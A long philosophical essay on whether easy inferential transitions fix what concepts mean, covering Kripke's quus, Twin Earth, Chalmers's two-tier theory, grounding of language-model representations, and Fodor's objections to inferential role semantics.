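Saul Kripke's argument of 1982, which he drew from Wittgenstein, concerns how a finite thinker could mean something that covers infinitely many cases. Kripke defines a function called "quus":

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Suppose we train a network only on sums of numbers below 57. Every example fits addition and quaddition equally well. Asked for 68 + 57, the network should answer 125 if its plus sign means addition and 5 if it means quaddition.

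Testing the system on 68 + 57 can rule out one alternative to addition, but not all of them. If it answers 125, it generalises as an adder would, and it doesn't mean quus as just defined. But Kripke's sceptic can redefine the function, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022). The new function agrees with addition for every pair of numbers small enough for the thinker to have any disposition to add them, and gives 5 for all other pairs. Any physical system has such a limit, so success with new cases moves the point of divergence further out without removing it.

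Kripke rejects the reply that "plus" must mean addition because addition is simpler than the new function. The sceptic lets us know everything about the thinker's past behaviour and state of mind, and asks which of those facts made "plus" mean addition. Simplicity gives an observer a reason to prefer one hypothesis about what the thinker means, but it does not explain what would make that hypothesis true. A built-in preference for simple functions would be a fact about the thinker, and could explain the answer 125, but it is another disposition and gives no answer in the cases where the thinker's other dispositions give none.

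Båve replies differently, by looking for simpler dispositions. He requires only very simple inferences for AND, and suggests that to mean addition, someone must likewise accept something obvious that could serve as a definition. Peacocke had proposed that they must accept the basic axioms of arithmetic that contain the plus sign. Båve finds this psychologically unrealistic and prefers an inference about counting: if there are m things of one kind and n of another, and nothing belongs to both kinds, then there are m + n things altogether. A child makes this kind of inference when she counts three cats and four dogs and concludes that there are seven pets.

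This excludes the original quus, since sixty cats and sixty dogs do not make five pets. But the redefined quus differs from addition only for numbers too large for anyone to think about, so someone who meant it would draw exactly the same inferences about cats and dogs as someone who meant addition.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, found that networks trained on sums up to a certain length were nearly perfect within that length, but their accuracy collapsed beyond it. They also gave several open language models from 2024 and 2025 an explicit rule for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 per cent of the sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 per cent with 35-digit numbers, while Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 82 per cent to zero. At five digits, only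 24 of Qwen's 90 correct sums came with a correct series of steps.

Barman and colleagues argue that a system that had learned the rule for addition should get worse gradually, as it reaches the limits of its memory or precision. A sudden collapse just past the training length is good evidence that a network has learned something narrower than addition. But a wrong answer isn't by itself evidence that the network means something other than addition. People also get sums of 35-digit numbers wrong, and we call their answers mistakes because we take these people to mean addition. We can call the network's answer a mistake only if we have already decided which function it is supposed to compute.

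He and Wu (2026), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, argue that some finite systems do settle the matter. They compare two learners that have to repeat a string of symbols backwards. One stores each symbol under its position, so if it has trained only on strings of up to 40 symbols, nothing in its training determines what it does at position 41. The other moves a counter up by one for each symbol it receives. To repeat the string backwards, it looks up the symbol it received when the counter last had its current value, outputs that symbol, and moves the counter down by one. It uses only whether two counter values are the same, not the values themselves. It can encounter only eight different situations, and strings of two symbols are enough to produce them all.

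He and Wu prove that for every position-reading learner, there is another that behaves identically on every training input but differently on some longer one. For learners that have a finite set of internal states and respond only to sameness, there is a finite size such that any learner correct on all inputs up to that size is correct on every input its memory can hold. They then built networks of this second kind and trained them on binary sums. With sums of up to ten symbols, the networks learned their own version of quus, which matched addition on the training sums but went wrong on longer ones. With sums of up to twenty symbols, the deviation almost vanished, and the networks added between 99.2 and 100 per cent of pairs of hundred-bit numbers exactly.

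This improves on pointing to past answers, because the rule that produces the short sums also determines the long ones. The sceptic can still say that addition and a rival function diverge only at sums too long for the network's memory. Although He and Wu can give the network a bigger memory without changing its rule, what it would then do is a fact about an enlarged machine. Kripke also rejects the reply that a thinker means addition because the thinker is a machine that embodies it.

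A further difficulty, closer to the swap of red and green, is that the rule determines which strings of symbols follow which, but not what the strings stand for. Suppose every numeral stood for twice its usual number. "3 + 4 = 7" would then mean that six plus eight is fourteen, and every other sum the network got right would also stay true, so even perfect addition would not settle which numbers the network was adding.

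### Water on Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. Oscar lives on Earth and Twin Oscar on Twin Earth, and neither knows any chemistry. They go from WATER to DRINKABLE equally fast and with equal conviction, and they reach for a glass in the same circumstances. But Oscar's concept applies to H₂O and Twin Oscar's to XYZ. If someone served Oscar a glass of XYZ and he thought "this is water", he would be mistaken.

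The permutation argument relies on interpretations that no one would seriously propose, whereas in the Twin Earth case the natural interpretations of Oscar and Twin Oscar differ even though their transitions are the same. We could distinguish the two by their wide conceptual roles, but only because those roles include causal connections with their surroundings as well as the transitions within each mind.

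The same case arises for language models. Suppose that writers on the two planets, before anyone discovered the chemistry, happened to produce exactly the same texts, and that engineers on each planet trained a model on them from the same starting point. The two models would have identical weights and make identical transitions. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* accepts that inferences alone don't determine reference, and appeals to the linguistic community a model may belong to. On that view, the models' words for water refer to different liquids because the texts trace back to different lakes.

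### Chalmers's two tiers

Chalmers proposes to keep inferentialism for most concepts and start from a few that get their content in another way. Theories that explain content by causes or biological functions work fairly well for perception, but seem hopeless for DEMOCRACY. Inferentialism is more promising for DEMOCRACY, but as a theory of all concepts it runs into permutations. Chalmers credits Karen Neander with pioneering the idea of using a different theory for each tier. His own version has four steps:

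1. A small stock of basic concepts forms the first tier. Candidates include concepts of colour, space, time, number and consciousness, along with I and NOW. RED, for example, may get its content from experiences of red.
2. All other concepts stand in an order above these, so that each depends only on concepts below it.
3. For each higher concept, we collect the a priori inferences, which need no support from observation, that the thinker is disposed to make between it and the concepts below.
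4. The concept applies, in each possible scenario, to whatever makes all these inferences truth-preserving. If several assignments would do this equally well, the content is indeterminate between them.

Suppose that MAN and UNMARRIED already have their contents, and that a thinker is disposed to infer "he is a bachelor" from "he is an unmarried man" and vice versa. The first inference preserves truth only if BACHELOR applies to all unmarried men, and the reverse inference only if it applies to nobody else. Only one assignment meets both requirements in every scenario.

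This blocks permutation because we can no longer reinterpret all the concepts together. If BACHELOR applied to a teapot while MAN kept its usual content, the thinker would move from a true thought about the teapot to the false thought that it is a man. RED and GREEN can't swap contents either, because experience has already given each its own.

The richer the first tier is, the more exchanges it blocks. If only the colour concepts had fixed contents, we could still exchange Fido for a teapot of the same colour, since no inference about colour would go wrong. Adding shape and location would block that exchange for a thinker whose inferences about dogs involved them. Chalmers also requires the inferences to preserve truth in all possible scenarios, which excludes assignments that work only because of how things happen to be.

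Addition is easy to define once NUMBER and SUCCESSOR, the concept of the next number, are in the first tier. Adding 0 to x gives x, and adding the successor of y to x gives the successor of x + y. Quus breaks the second rule. Since 56 quus 56 is 112, the rule requires 56 quus 57 to be 113, but it is 5. Chalmers concludes that finite dispositions can fix a concept with infinitely many applications. A sceptic will ask what makes SUCCESSOR mean the next number and not a function that gives different results for numbers larger than anyone has thought of. Chalmers expects the first tier to settle this, so his answer to Kripke depends on his account of that tier.

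Chalmers accepts that in the case of Oscar and Twin Oscar, inferential role alone doesn't determine reference, which also depends on the environment. The two share a condition, roughly that water is the main clear, drinkable liquid around here. H₂O meets the condition on Earth and XYZ meets it on Twin Earth. Chalmers calls such a condition a primary intension, a rule that specifies what the concept applies to for each way the world might turn out to be. Inferences fix the rule, and the rule together with the world fixes the referent.

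#### Why dispositions rather than norms

Chalmers finds it problematic to make a concept's content depend on the inferences a thinker ought to draw. Someone who believes that Anna's brother is a bachelor ought to conclude that he is unmarried, presumably because BACHELOR applies only to unmarried people. If the norm holds because of the content, it can't also be what gives the concept that content. A disposition to infer might avoid this circularity by depending on more basic psychological facts, which we could describe without saying what the concept is about. But intuitively, people also draw inferences because of what their concepts mean, which would make this account circular too. Chalmers replies that this is only an intuition about what causes thoughts, and gives it up for the inferences that fix content.

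Dispositions also raise a problem, because people are disposed to make many inferences that have nothing to do with a concept's content. Someone may infer UNTIDY from BACHELOR without hesitation. Chalmers wants to count only a priori inferences, but whether an inference is a priori seems to depend on content too, so he needs a psychological criterion instead. One candidate is Peacocke's primitive compulsion, understood purely as a fact about what the thinker finds compelling. Chalmers also mentions a refusal ever to give up the inference and a distinctive feeling that accompanies it. He admits that all three are imperfect, since a person might find an inference about bachelors' kitchens primitively compelling.

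Ease could therefore matter to content by selecting inferences. Chalmers allows the mark to come in degrees, with more strongly marked inferences counting for more. This would help with concepts like KNOWLEDGE, where most simple inferences have exceptions. If a woman correctly believes that it is noon and has good reason to, we infer that she knows it, but we change our minds on learning that she looked at a stopped clock. The weights would have to reflect which inference overrides which. How often a transition occurs would be a poor guide to these weights, as it was with DOG and LEASH.

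#### What the proposal concedes

The largest concession is that the theory needs a first tier. Transitions fix the content of BACHELOR only because other concepts already have content, so the theory doesn't explain how content arises from transitions alone. Chalmers also takes inference and judgment for granted, and both already involve content. He doubts that science can fully explain the first tier, because he thinks it may rest on direct acquaintance with things like colours and one's own experiences.

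Chalmers limits his claim to people who have mastered a concept, and he seeks only sufficient conditions for the concept to have its content. The patient who thinks that arthritis can spread to the thigh has not mastered ARTHRITIS. Chalmers suggests that such a patient may still be ready to infer, from "I have arthritis", that they have the disease the community calls by that name. Their concept would then apply to the same things as the doctors' concept. He thinks the hardest problem is to pick out the inferences that fix content without going in a circle, and he is "far from entirely confident" that anyone can solve it.

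Chalmers finds the same two-tier structure in work by philosophers who don't call themselves inferentialists. In *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality* (2018), Angela Mendelovici holds that mental states have immediate contents, which come from what it is like to be in them. These are often sparse, and a person thinking about democracy may have little more in mind than a word and a vague image. The thought also has derived contents, which depend on how the person could spell it out in terms of immediate ones. Chalmers treats this spelling out as a kind of inferential role, with immediate contents as the first tier and derived contents as the second. On this version, a network that felt nothing would have no first tier, so its other states would have nothing to derive their contents from.

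### What could supply a first tier in a network?

A network might still have a first tier if causes and functions can give states their content without consciousness. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that they can in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). A language model turns each piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and computes further vectors from it. The vector grounding problem is to explain how these vectors could refer to anything in the world without people to interpret them. In 1990, Stevan Harnad raised the same problem for older programs, using the example of someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which each entry leads only to more Chinese words.

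Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that relations among representations, including inferential ones, are not enough to fix what a word means. They make an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they take part in. A model that has learned those inferences might need nothing more to have the concept AND, but its concept DOG would also have to be connected to actual dogs.

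In mainstream theories of representation, a state must meet two conditions to represent something in the world. It must carry information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire. It must also have the function of carrying that information, because evolution or learning selected it for doing so. This function makes error possible. Smoke has no such function, so it can't misrepresent fire. Certain neurons in the visual cortex do have the function of detecting edges, so they misrepresent when an optical illusion activates them where there is no edge.

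Language models carry information about the world through the people who wrote their training texts. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think it matters that this connection is indirect, since most people can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it. It is harder to show that a model's internal states have the function of tracking the world, because engineers first train the model to predict the next piece of text, and success at this seems to depend only on text. But they usually train chatbots further, using human judgments of which of two answers is better. If the judges prefer accurate answers, this training strengthens internal states that help the model give them. Those states then have the function of tracking the facts, and they can have this function even if the model often makes mistakes.

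The argument is most convincing in its simplest example, in which judges rank answers only by how true they are. Real judges can reward only what they believe to be true. If they all thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would favour states that led the model to say so. One could then argue that these states have the function of tracking the judges' beliefs, which usually match the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the judges are trying to reward truth, much as evolution can select a detector that is sometimes fooled. Still, it is unclear why training would select for truth rather than approval when the two differ.

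Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about whether prediction alone could produce such functions. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned only to predict moves from written records of the board game Othello. It developed internal states that encode which player holds each square. When researchers altered these states as if a piece had changed sides, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board. Tracking the board helped it predict moves, so training could have selected the states because they track the board. But Othello has strict rules and a fixed set of pieces and squares, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect training on ordinary text to have this effect only in limited areas. Even there, they claim only that the states refer to something, not that the model understands anything.

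They also don't think that cameras or robot bodies are enough. CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions, may have states that serve only to match them. Attaching a trained language model to a robot changes nothing unless success and failure in the world then shape the model's states.

They imagine an untrained network whose random weights happen to match those of a fully trained model. It would make the same transitions, at the same speed and with the same probabilities, but on their account none of its states would be about anything, because no training had given them functions. If they are right, even a complete description of a network's transitions would not tell us whether it has any content.

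A network could also have content that does not match ours. In a later blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a network's states might track features that matter for prediction or reward without corresponding to any human concept. Such states would be a poor starting point for a two-tier theory, which needs a first tier from which the network's later concepts, such as DOG and BACHELOR, can get their contents. A few states that track squares on a board would still leave most of the others open to permutation.

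### Correspondences that a network uses

Researchers have found that the internal states of language models often mirror the structure of things in the world. Abdou and colleagues found that the similarities among models' patterns of activity for colour words partly matched the similarities among the colours. Gurnee and Tegmark found directions in the activity of other models that correspond to position in space and time. But this shared structure may not be enough to show that the models represent colours and places.

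Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns against concluding that easy transitions fix what a concept is about. A structural correspondence matches inner states with outer things so that relations among the states mirror relations among the things. Such correspondences are very easy to find. For example, the distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to mirror the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but the frog does not represent asteroids. Also, since a correspondence consists only of matching relations, a structure with any symmetry can be matched to the same things in more than one way, with the states paired differently each time.

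According to Williams, a correspondence can give states their content only if the system exploits it. The system's processing must be sensitive to the relations among its inner states, and its success at some task must depend on how well those relations match relations in the outside world. Rats seem to meet both conditions. Cells in a rat's hippocampus respond to particular places, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. On several models of how rats plan routes, the rat uses these relations between cells to find a short way to its goal, and reaches it only if they match the layout of its surroundings.

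Some evidence suggests that language models are sensitive to relations of this kind. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that a model asked for the capital of Poland added a vector to its internal state, which moved the state from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same vector while the model was processing "China", the state moved towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so the mechanism is more complicated than one addition.

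It is less clear what counts as success. Suppose that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone has heard, and a model still answers "Warsaw". The model has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. Williams uses the model's training to decide which task it has. Training on prediction alone rewards the likely word, whether or not it is true. Further training on human judgments of honesty and helpfulness can reward true answers because they are true, which gives the model a task where success depends on the world. A model whose only task is prediction might still represent real capitals as a step towards working out what people are likely to write.

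The structure of language resembles the structure of the world, so it is hard to tell which of the two a model's internal states mirror. Its colour states might mirror how people use colour words, and mirror the colours only because the words do. To separate the two, Williams proposes changing a model's internal geometry to fit the facts more closely, then changing it to fit word statistics more closely, and comparing the effects on the model's success. Capitals would make a good test case, since people probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, the capital.

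Chen and colleagues came close to this in 2023. They pushed two models' internal states for cities towards or away from the cities' real positions on the map, then asked which country each city was in. Pushing them away made the answers considerably less accurate. But both models had learned only by prediction, so Williams thinks the right measure of success was how probable their answers were, not how accurate. The experiment also left out the comparison with word statistics, so the results fit equally well whether a model represents where Tokyo is or only which words people tend to use with "Tokyo".

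## Is ease either necessary or sufficient for having a concept?

Even if causes or functions determine what DOG applies to, having the concept might still require moving easily from it to certain other concepts. A thinker who had DOG without these easy transitions would be a counterexample. A bolder claim is that the easy transitions are enough for having DOG, which would be false if someone could make them all and still lack the concept.

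### Slow reasoners and dissenting experts

Foster and Ichikawa (2023), in *Normative Inference Tickets*, describe a student who has not yet learned De Morgan's laws, one of which leads from "not both P and Q" to "not P or not Q". The student has no immediate reaction to this step but can confirm it with truth tables. After the student learns the law, the step becomes almost a reflex. It would be odd to say that the student has only now acquired the concepts AND, OR and NOT, since drawing up the tables already required all three.

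Peacocke and Båve can agree, because they require only much simpler steps, such as the one from "it is cold and wet" to "it is wet". But if a man's whole mind ran at a hundredth of the usual speed, even a simple step that takes others half a second would take him nearly a minute, and he would surely still have the concept AND. Båve could allow for him by letting the "appropriate time" for an inference depend on how fast the thinker does everything else, but then speed in seconds would no longer matter.

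Suppose a woman with a brain injury thinks "it is cold and wet" but draws no conclusion until she reminds herself that both halves of such a thought have to be true. She then concludes that it is wet, and she never gets this wrong. Her inference rests on the reminder, so it isn't immediate, and she seems to fail both Peacocke's condition and Båve's. But the reminder is itself a thought about two things being true together. If she goes straight from it to the truth of the second half, she does make the immediate transition, using a different representation of conjunction. If every such step needed another reminder, she would never reach a conclusion. So a thinker doesn't need to be quick, but even the most laborious reasoning depends on some steps that need no further reasoning.

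Timothy Williamson argues that an expert can have a concept while rejecting one of its most basic inferences. For example, the logician Vann McGee concluded in 1985 that modus ponens is not always valid, yet it would be absurd to say that he does not understand "if". His counterexample involves the American presidential election of 1980. Polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. A reader of the polls could believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if it wasn't Reagan, it would be Anderson. By modus ponens, it follows that if it wasn't Reagan, it would be Anderson. That seems false, since Carter had a much better chance than Anderson.

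Chalmers answers that logicians who have mastered a concept will still be disposed to make the standard inference in their own thinking, whatever their theory. This is plausible for McGee, who objected to the inference only for conditionals that contain other conditionals. Given "if it rained, the streets are wet" and "it rained", he presumably concluded "the streets are wet" as readily as anyone. He would also have the concept IF under a definition modelled on Båve's, just as the eccentric logician had AND.

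Felt compulsion is harder to defend against such experts. A logician who has worked with a deviant theory for forty years may no longer feel any pull towards the standard conclusion, and would then fail a condition like Peacocke's. Båve would ask what she would infer without the theory. Her old habit might return at once, or it might have died out. If it has died out, he has to say that she no longer has the concept she writes about.

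### Giving up a premise

In *Understanding the Logical Constants and Dispositions*, Besson (2010) presents a problem for dispositional accounts that doesn't depend on experts. In the example, you plan to buy an ice cream and believe that you will. Then you look at your watch and realise that if you buy one, you will miss your train. You give up the ice cream instead of concluding that you will miss your train.

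Suppose that understanding "if" requires a disposition to infer q whenever you believe p and "if p then q". You believe that you will buy ice cream, and that if you buy it, a certain result will follow. Instead of inferring that the result will follow, you decide not to buy the ice cream. Besson holds that a disposition always shows itself when the conditions for it obtain, so on this account you have lost the disposition, and with it your understanding of "if". But you decided against the ice cream because you understood what buying it would lead to.

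One could insist that you did infer that you would miss the train, and then gave up that conclusion. Besson replies that the only motive for saying so is to save the theory. The supposed belief might last a nanosecond, hardly long enough to count as a belief. People also get distracted and draw no conclusion from their premises.

In Boghossian's more flexible proposal, the disposition is either to infer q or to reject one of the premises. Besson points out that believing p and "if p then q" does not lead anyone to reject p unless they also think that q is false. Boghossian's single disposition must therefore be split into several, each with its own trigger. One is the disposition to infer q from the two premises, which brings back the original problem. Another looks very much like modus tollens, which would mean that nobody could understand "if" without understanding "not".

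Båve has a better reply. He counts a step from a mere supposition as an inference, and you do seem to take one in the example. You suppose that you buy the ice cream, conclude under that supposition that you miss the train, and drop the plan because you dislike the result. You never have to believe that you will miss the train. He also covers distraction, by asking only about inferences that the thinker considers. Besson's example therefore refutes accounts on which believing the premises must produce belief in the conclusion, including any account that measures ease by how often one belief follows another, but not every account that appeals to what a thinker would infer.

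Besson proposes that understanding "if" includes knowing that p and "if p then q" together entail q. Knowing this gives you a reason to infer q but doesn't oblige you to. To the objection that this expects too much of children, she answers that reliable reasoning with modus ponens may come quite late. She adds that people can have the concept of entailment without fully grasping it, as Putnam had the concepts ELM and BEECH without being able to tell the trees apart. However, her view seems to imply that someone who knows this truth but never acts on it still understands "if". The tortoise in Lewis Carroll's dialogue accepts every premise put to it, including the premise that the others entail the conclusion, yet doesn't draw the conclusion, and it is natural to suspect that it hasn't understood.

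### Concepts that people only partly understand

Tyler Burge describes a patient who thinks that arthritis can spread to the thigh, and who therefore lacks doctors' readiness to go from ARTHRITIS to IN A JOINT. Burge used the case to argue that people can think with concepts they incompletely understand. If, as Chalmers holds, such people have the concept without having mastered it, then ease is not necessary for having a concept, though it may be a condition for mastering one.

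Many philosophers explain these cases by deference. The patient relies on doctors, who understand arthritis fully. Greenberg (2010), in *Thoughts Without Masters*, argues that deference can't be the whole explanation, because people also have thoughts involving concepts that no one fully grasps. Seventeenth-century mathematicians may be an example. They were the experts of their time, so they had no one to defer to, yet they reasoned successfully about instantaneous rates of change long before anyone could say satisfactorily what such a rate was.

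Greenberg criticizes what he calls the achievement view, on which having a thought with a given concept means exercising an ability, such as the ability to make certain inferences or sort objects into categories. He prefers the responsibility view, on which a belief involves a concept if the thinker is answerable to a standard associated with that concept, even if the thinker is unable to meet it. In his example, Bruno takes the train because he believes that safety matters more than price. Bruno might be a poor judge of safety and assume without reflection that whatever is comfortable is safe. His belief would still be about safety, as long as the standard for safety, and not the one for comfort, determined whether he was right.

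On this view, no particular transition is necessary for having a concept. But Greenberg needs to explain why Bruno is answerable to the standard for safety while a parrot that repeats "safety first" is not. A natural answer is that Bruno can draw some conclusions about safety and revise them when people object. If so, some readiness to make transitions is necessary, although two people could both have SAFETY without sharing any easy transitions.

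### Easy transitions that go wrong

Some transitions are easy but bad. Foster and Ichikawa study "normative inference tickets", which are automatic and largely unreflective routes to conclusions about what is good or what people should do. Some of these are harmless. In one of their examples, a Dungeons & Dragons group knows that one member gets sleepy after ten, so a glance at the clock is enough for everyone to conclude that they should stop. Others are harmful. With CAT LADY, people infer that a woman who has five cats is unmarried and undesirable. When a woman accuses a man and he denies it, describing the case as "he said, she said" encourages people to suspend judgment, even though one of the two may be far more credible, or an investigation might settle the matter.

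Foster and Ichikawa use stereotypes, the features people regard as characteristic of a category, to explain how easy such transitions are. The closer a feature is to the core of the stereotype, the more easily people infer it. For most people, "Rover is a dog" leads more readily to "Rover is a pet" than to "Rover isn't allowed in apartments". If this is right, ease mostly reflects how typical a feature seems, and a person can change their view of the typical dog without losing the concept DOG.

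Foster and Ichikawa take no stand on what concepts are, which leaves open whether someone who easily makes a bad transition lacks a concept or has a bad one. In the case of Prior's "tonk", there is more likely no concept to have. Chalmers argues that the two rules for "tonk" could define a concept only if both were a priori. If both were, it would be a priori that anything follows from anything, which it isn't. So "tonk" is a counterexample to the claim that any easy transitions are enough for a concept.

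Michael Dummett's example is "Boche", an old term of abuse for Germans. He thought its meaning involved two transitions, from "he is German" to "he is a Boche" and from there to "he is barbarous and unusually cruel", and that removing either would change the meaning. He objected that adding the word to a language lets people infer a man's cruelty from his nationality, which they could not do before. Logicians call an addition "conservative" if it allows no new inferences between statements that don't contain the new word, so neither "Boche" nor "tonk" is conservative.

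If both transitions belonged to the concept, Peacocke would have to treat BOCHE just like TONK, and so would Chalmers in the strict version of his theory. They require such transitions to preserve truth, and these two can't both do so if even one German is gentle, since he would fall under BOCHE by the first transition but not by the second. But people did think in these terms, and historians can report their thoughts, so they more plausibly had a bad concept than no concept.

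That suggests that at least one of the easy transitions was not part of the concept. Foster and Ichikawa imagine an English veteran of the First World War who befriends a German gardener and decides that this German, unlike most, is not a "Boche". The veteran makes an exception to the first transition but keeps the word and the prejudice. Foster and Ichikawa think bigots often tolerate such exceptions, and that this is part of what makes these words so harmful, since meeting a gentle German doesn't change the veteran's mind about the rest.

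Foster and Ichikawa make a similar point about "conspiracy theory". Charles Pigden compares the term to "tonk", because people go from "this theory posits a conspiracy" to "this is a conspiracy theory" and then to "this is crazy". But nearly everyone believes that al-Qaeda members conspired to attack the World Trade Center in 2001, and Foster and Ichikawa doubt that ordinary speakers would call this belief a conspiracy theory. So the first transition is easy but not always automatic.

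All these examples involve bad transitions. Fodor offers a counterexample to sufficiency in which the transitions are right. He imagines a disease, "conjunctivitis", whose victims accept a conjunction if and only if they accept both halves. Because the disease makes them do this, he argues, it doesn't establish that they have AND. A person who has the concept must accept the conclusion partly because they have understood it and the premises.

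This is convincing if the victims merely nod at sentences, but Peacocke and Båve never claimed that nodding was enough. Suppose the victims have thoughts with two halves and a connecting part, and they infer each half from the whole and the whole from both halves, whatever the halves are about. Then it is much less clear what they lack. Their habit has an odd cause, but our own habit of reasoning with "and" also has some cause in the brain.

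### Which transitions count?

Anyone who meets a counterexample can try to improve the definition. Fodor has three arguments to show that no definition of this kind will work. The first is about how to choose the inferences on which having a concept depends:

1. If having a concept consists partly in being ready to make inferences with it, then either all of those inferences count or only some do.
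2. If they all count, no two people share a concept, because practically everyone has some eccentric beliefs about practically everything.
3. People do share concepts.
4. If only some inferences count, there must be a principle that selects them. This requires a distinction between analytic inferences, which are valid in virtue of meaning, and all the others.
5. No one has been able to explain what that distinction could be.

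The second premise describes holism, whose consequences Fodor finds preposterous. Two people could never disagree, because they would never be using the same concepts. Nobody could remember what they used to believe, since their concepts would have changed along with their beliefs. Even modus ponens would be a fallacy, because accepting the conclusion would alter the concepts in the premises. Some holists reply that people need only have similar concepts, but Fodor rejects this too.

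The last two premises concern molecularism. Fodor asks what would make an inference analytic, rather than relying on W. V. Quine's complaint that we can't tell which inferences are. One traditional answer is that complex concepts contain others, so the inference from BACHELOR to UNMARRIED is analytic because UNMARRIED is part of BACHELOR. Fodor sees no reason to believe that it is, or that DIE is part of KILL. Another answer is that people made such inferences valid by convention, but it is hard to say when anyone stipulated that BACHELOR applies only to unmarried men. And "copper is a metal" seems true at least partly because copper is a metal, whatever anyone has stipulated.

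Horsey (2006) shows how to do without the first of these answers. He accepts Fodor's view that the concepts we express with single words have no internal structure, but adds rules of inference that help to determine their content. BACHELOR could then be unstructured, and the mind could still have a rule for inferring UNMARRIED from it. Bradley Rives defends a similar combination. Combining the two ideas removes an objection to having such rules, but it does not settle which rules help to determine content, because a mind could store a rule from BACHELOR to UNTIDY in the same way.

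Chalmers selects inferences on principle by counting only a priori ones, which includes UNMARRIED and excludes UNTIDY. He accepts the distinction between a priori and other inferences, which Fodor rejects, and thinks Quine's arguments against it fail. But he still has no reliable psychological mark for telling which inferences are a priori.

Verdejo (2013) thinks the dispute isn't about analyticity. Fodor concedes that Quine did not refute the analytic/synthetic distinction, and Peacocke rejects truth in virtue of meaning but selects inferences by other means. Molecularists need a principled way to select inferences, and they would still need one if everyone agreed that some truths are analytic. This correction is fair, but molecularists still have to provide that principle, as Fodor argued.

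The argument applies to every kind of inferentialism, since even someone who defines a concept by the inferences people ought to make has to choose among those inferences. Choosing transitions by ease makes the problem worse, as the network that went more readily from DOG to LEASH than to ANIMAL illustrates. Ease also varies from person to person. Foster and Ichikawa expect the stereotypes attached to "he said, she said" to differ with people's politics, so if only the easiest transitions counted, voters for different parties might not share the concept. *Posséder un concept selon Peacocke* raises the related objection that Peacocke's conditions violate the requirement that different people be able to share a concept.

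### Combining concepts

Fodor's second argument starts from the fact that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. People can also think an unlimited number of new thoughts. The usual explanation is compositionality, which means that thoughts get their content from the concepts in them and the way these are put together. Someone who has BROWN and COW therefore needs nothing more, apart from the ability to combine them, to have BROWN COW. The argument then goes as follows:

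1. Nobody can recognise every dog. Some are too far away, some died long ago without leaving a trace, and some may look too much like cats. So having DOG can require at most that one recognise good examples in good conditions.
2. The same is true of inference. Someone who has mastered modus ponens may fail to recognise it when one of the premises is half a million words long.
3. Good examples and good conditions for a combined concept do not follow from those for its parts.
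4. So a person could meet the conditions for both parts and fail to meet the conditions for the combination.
5. If those conditions were part of having the concepts, someone could have BROWN and COW and be unable to think of a brown cow.

Fodor supports the third premise with an invented species, the night-flying bluebird. Daylight is best for recognising blue things, but night is best for recognising things that fly at night. The bird might also have a song that no other creature sings after dark, and nobody could learn that fact by being good at spotting blue things and night-fliers. Similarly, a good example of a pet fish is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish, and a fishbowl is a poor place to look for a typical example of either.

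Peacocke can naturally reply that only simple concepts require separate abilities. In the second part of his theory, he explains how the possession condition for a concept determines what the concept applies to. Once this is settled for BLUE and BIRD, BLUE BIRD applies to whatever falls under both, and a thinker who has the two concepts and can combine them has BLUE BIRD, even if they can't recognise a blue bird. Fodor's argument works only if a combined concept has its own recognition test, which nothing in Peacocke's theory requires.

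Inferences can also pass from the parts of a concept to the whole. In an example from Foster and Ichikawa, people who believe that Clifford is a big red dog infer from his being big that he is not tiny. This inference depends on one part of the combined concept, and people can equally make it about big red buses.

The associative strengths for two concepts don't determine the strength for their combination. Suppose there are a hundred pets and a hundred fish, and that only two animals are both. Two of the pets live in bowls, and so do two of the fish. A system whose associations match these frequencies goes from PET to BOWL with a probability of 0.02, and likewise from FISH to BOWL. If the animals in bowls are the two pet fish, the probability of BOWL given PET FISH should be 1. If they are two pet turtles and two laboratory fish, it should be 0. The strengths for PET and FISH are 0.02 in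 both cases.

Fodor's second argument is therefore much stronger against accounts based on ease than against inferentialism in general. A theorist who selects a few inferences for simple concepts can answer it as Peacocke can, but one who identifies having PET FISH with having associations of the right strengths must explain how anyone could have the concept before learning those associations.

### Does the definition presuppose the concept?

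The third argument is that inferring and sorting can reveal a concept only in someone who already has it. If dogs are the only things that bark, a person who has BARKER but not DOG can still sort dogs from everything else. Asking how they would sort a dog that didn't bark would usually tell the two concepts apart. But Fodor points out that no possible case could distinguish someone who sorts by TRIANGLE from someone who sorts by CLOSED TRILATERAL, a closed figure with three sides, because the two concepts apply to all the same possible figures. He concludes that sorting shows that a person has TRIANGLE only if they sort by that concept, which they can't do without having it.

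On inference, Fodor targets Peacocke's requirement that thinkers find the transitions for AND compelling because of their form. He asks what "because" means. If it means only that the form causes thinkers to find the transitions compelling, the victims of conjunctivitis might meet the requirement. If it means that the form is their reason, we need to know what sort of form this is.

A thinker might accept an inference because of its logical form, which is what remains of a sentence after we replace everything but the logical words with letters. The logical form of "it is cold and it is wet" is "p and q", and Fodor argues that nobody can accept an inference because of this form without already having the concept AND. The thinker might instead rely on syntactic form, the way the parts of the sentence fit together. But "p and q" and "p or q" have the same syntax, and only the first entails p.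 The thinker has to know what "and" means to see why. Either way, Fodor thinks, the thinker needs the concept in order to meet the condition for having it.

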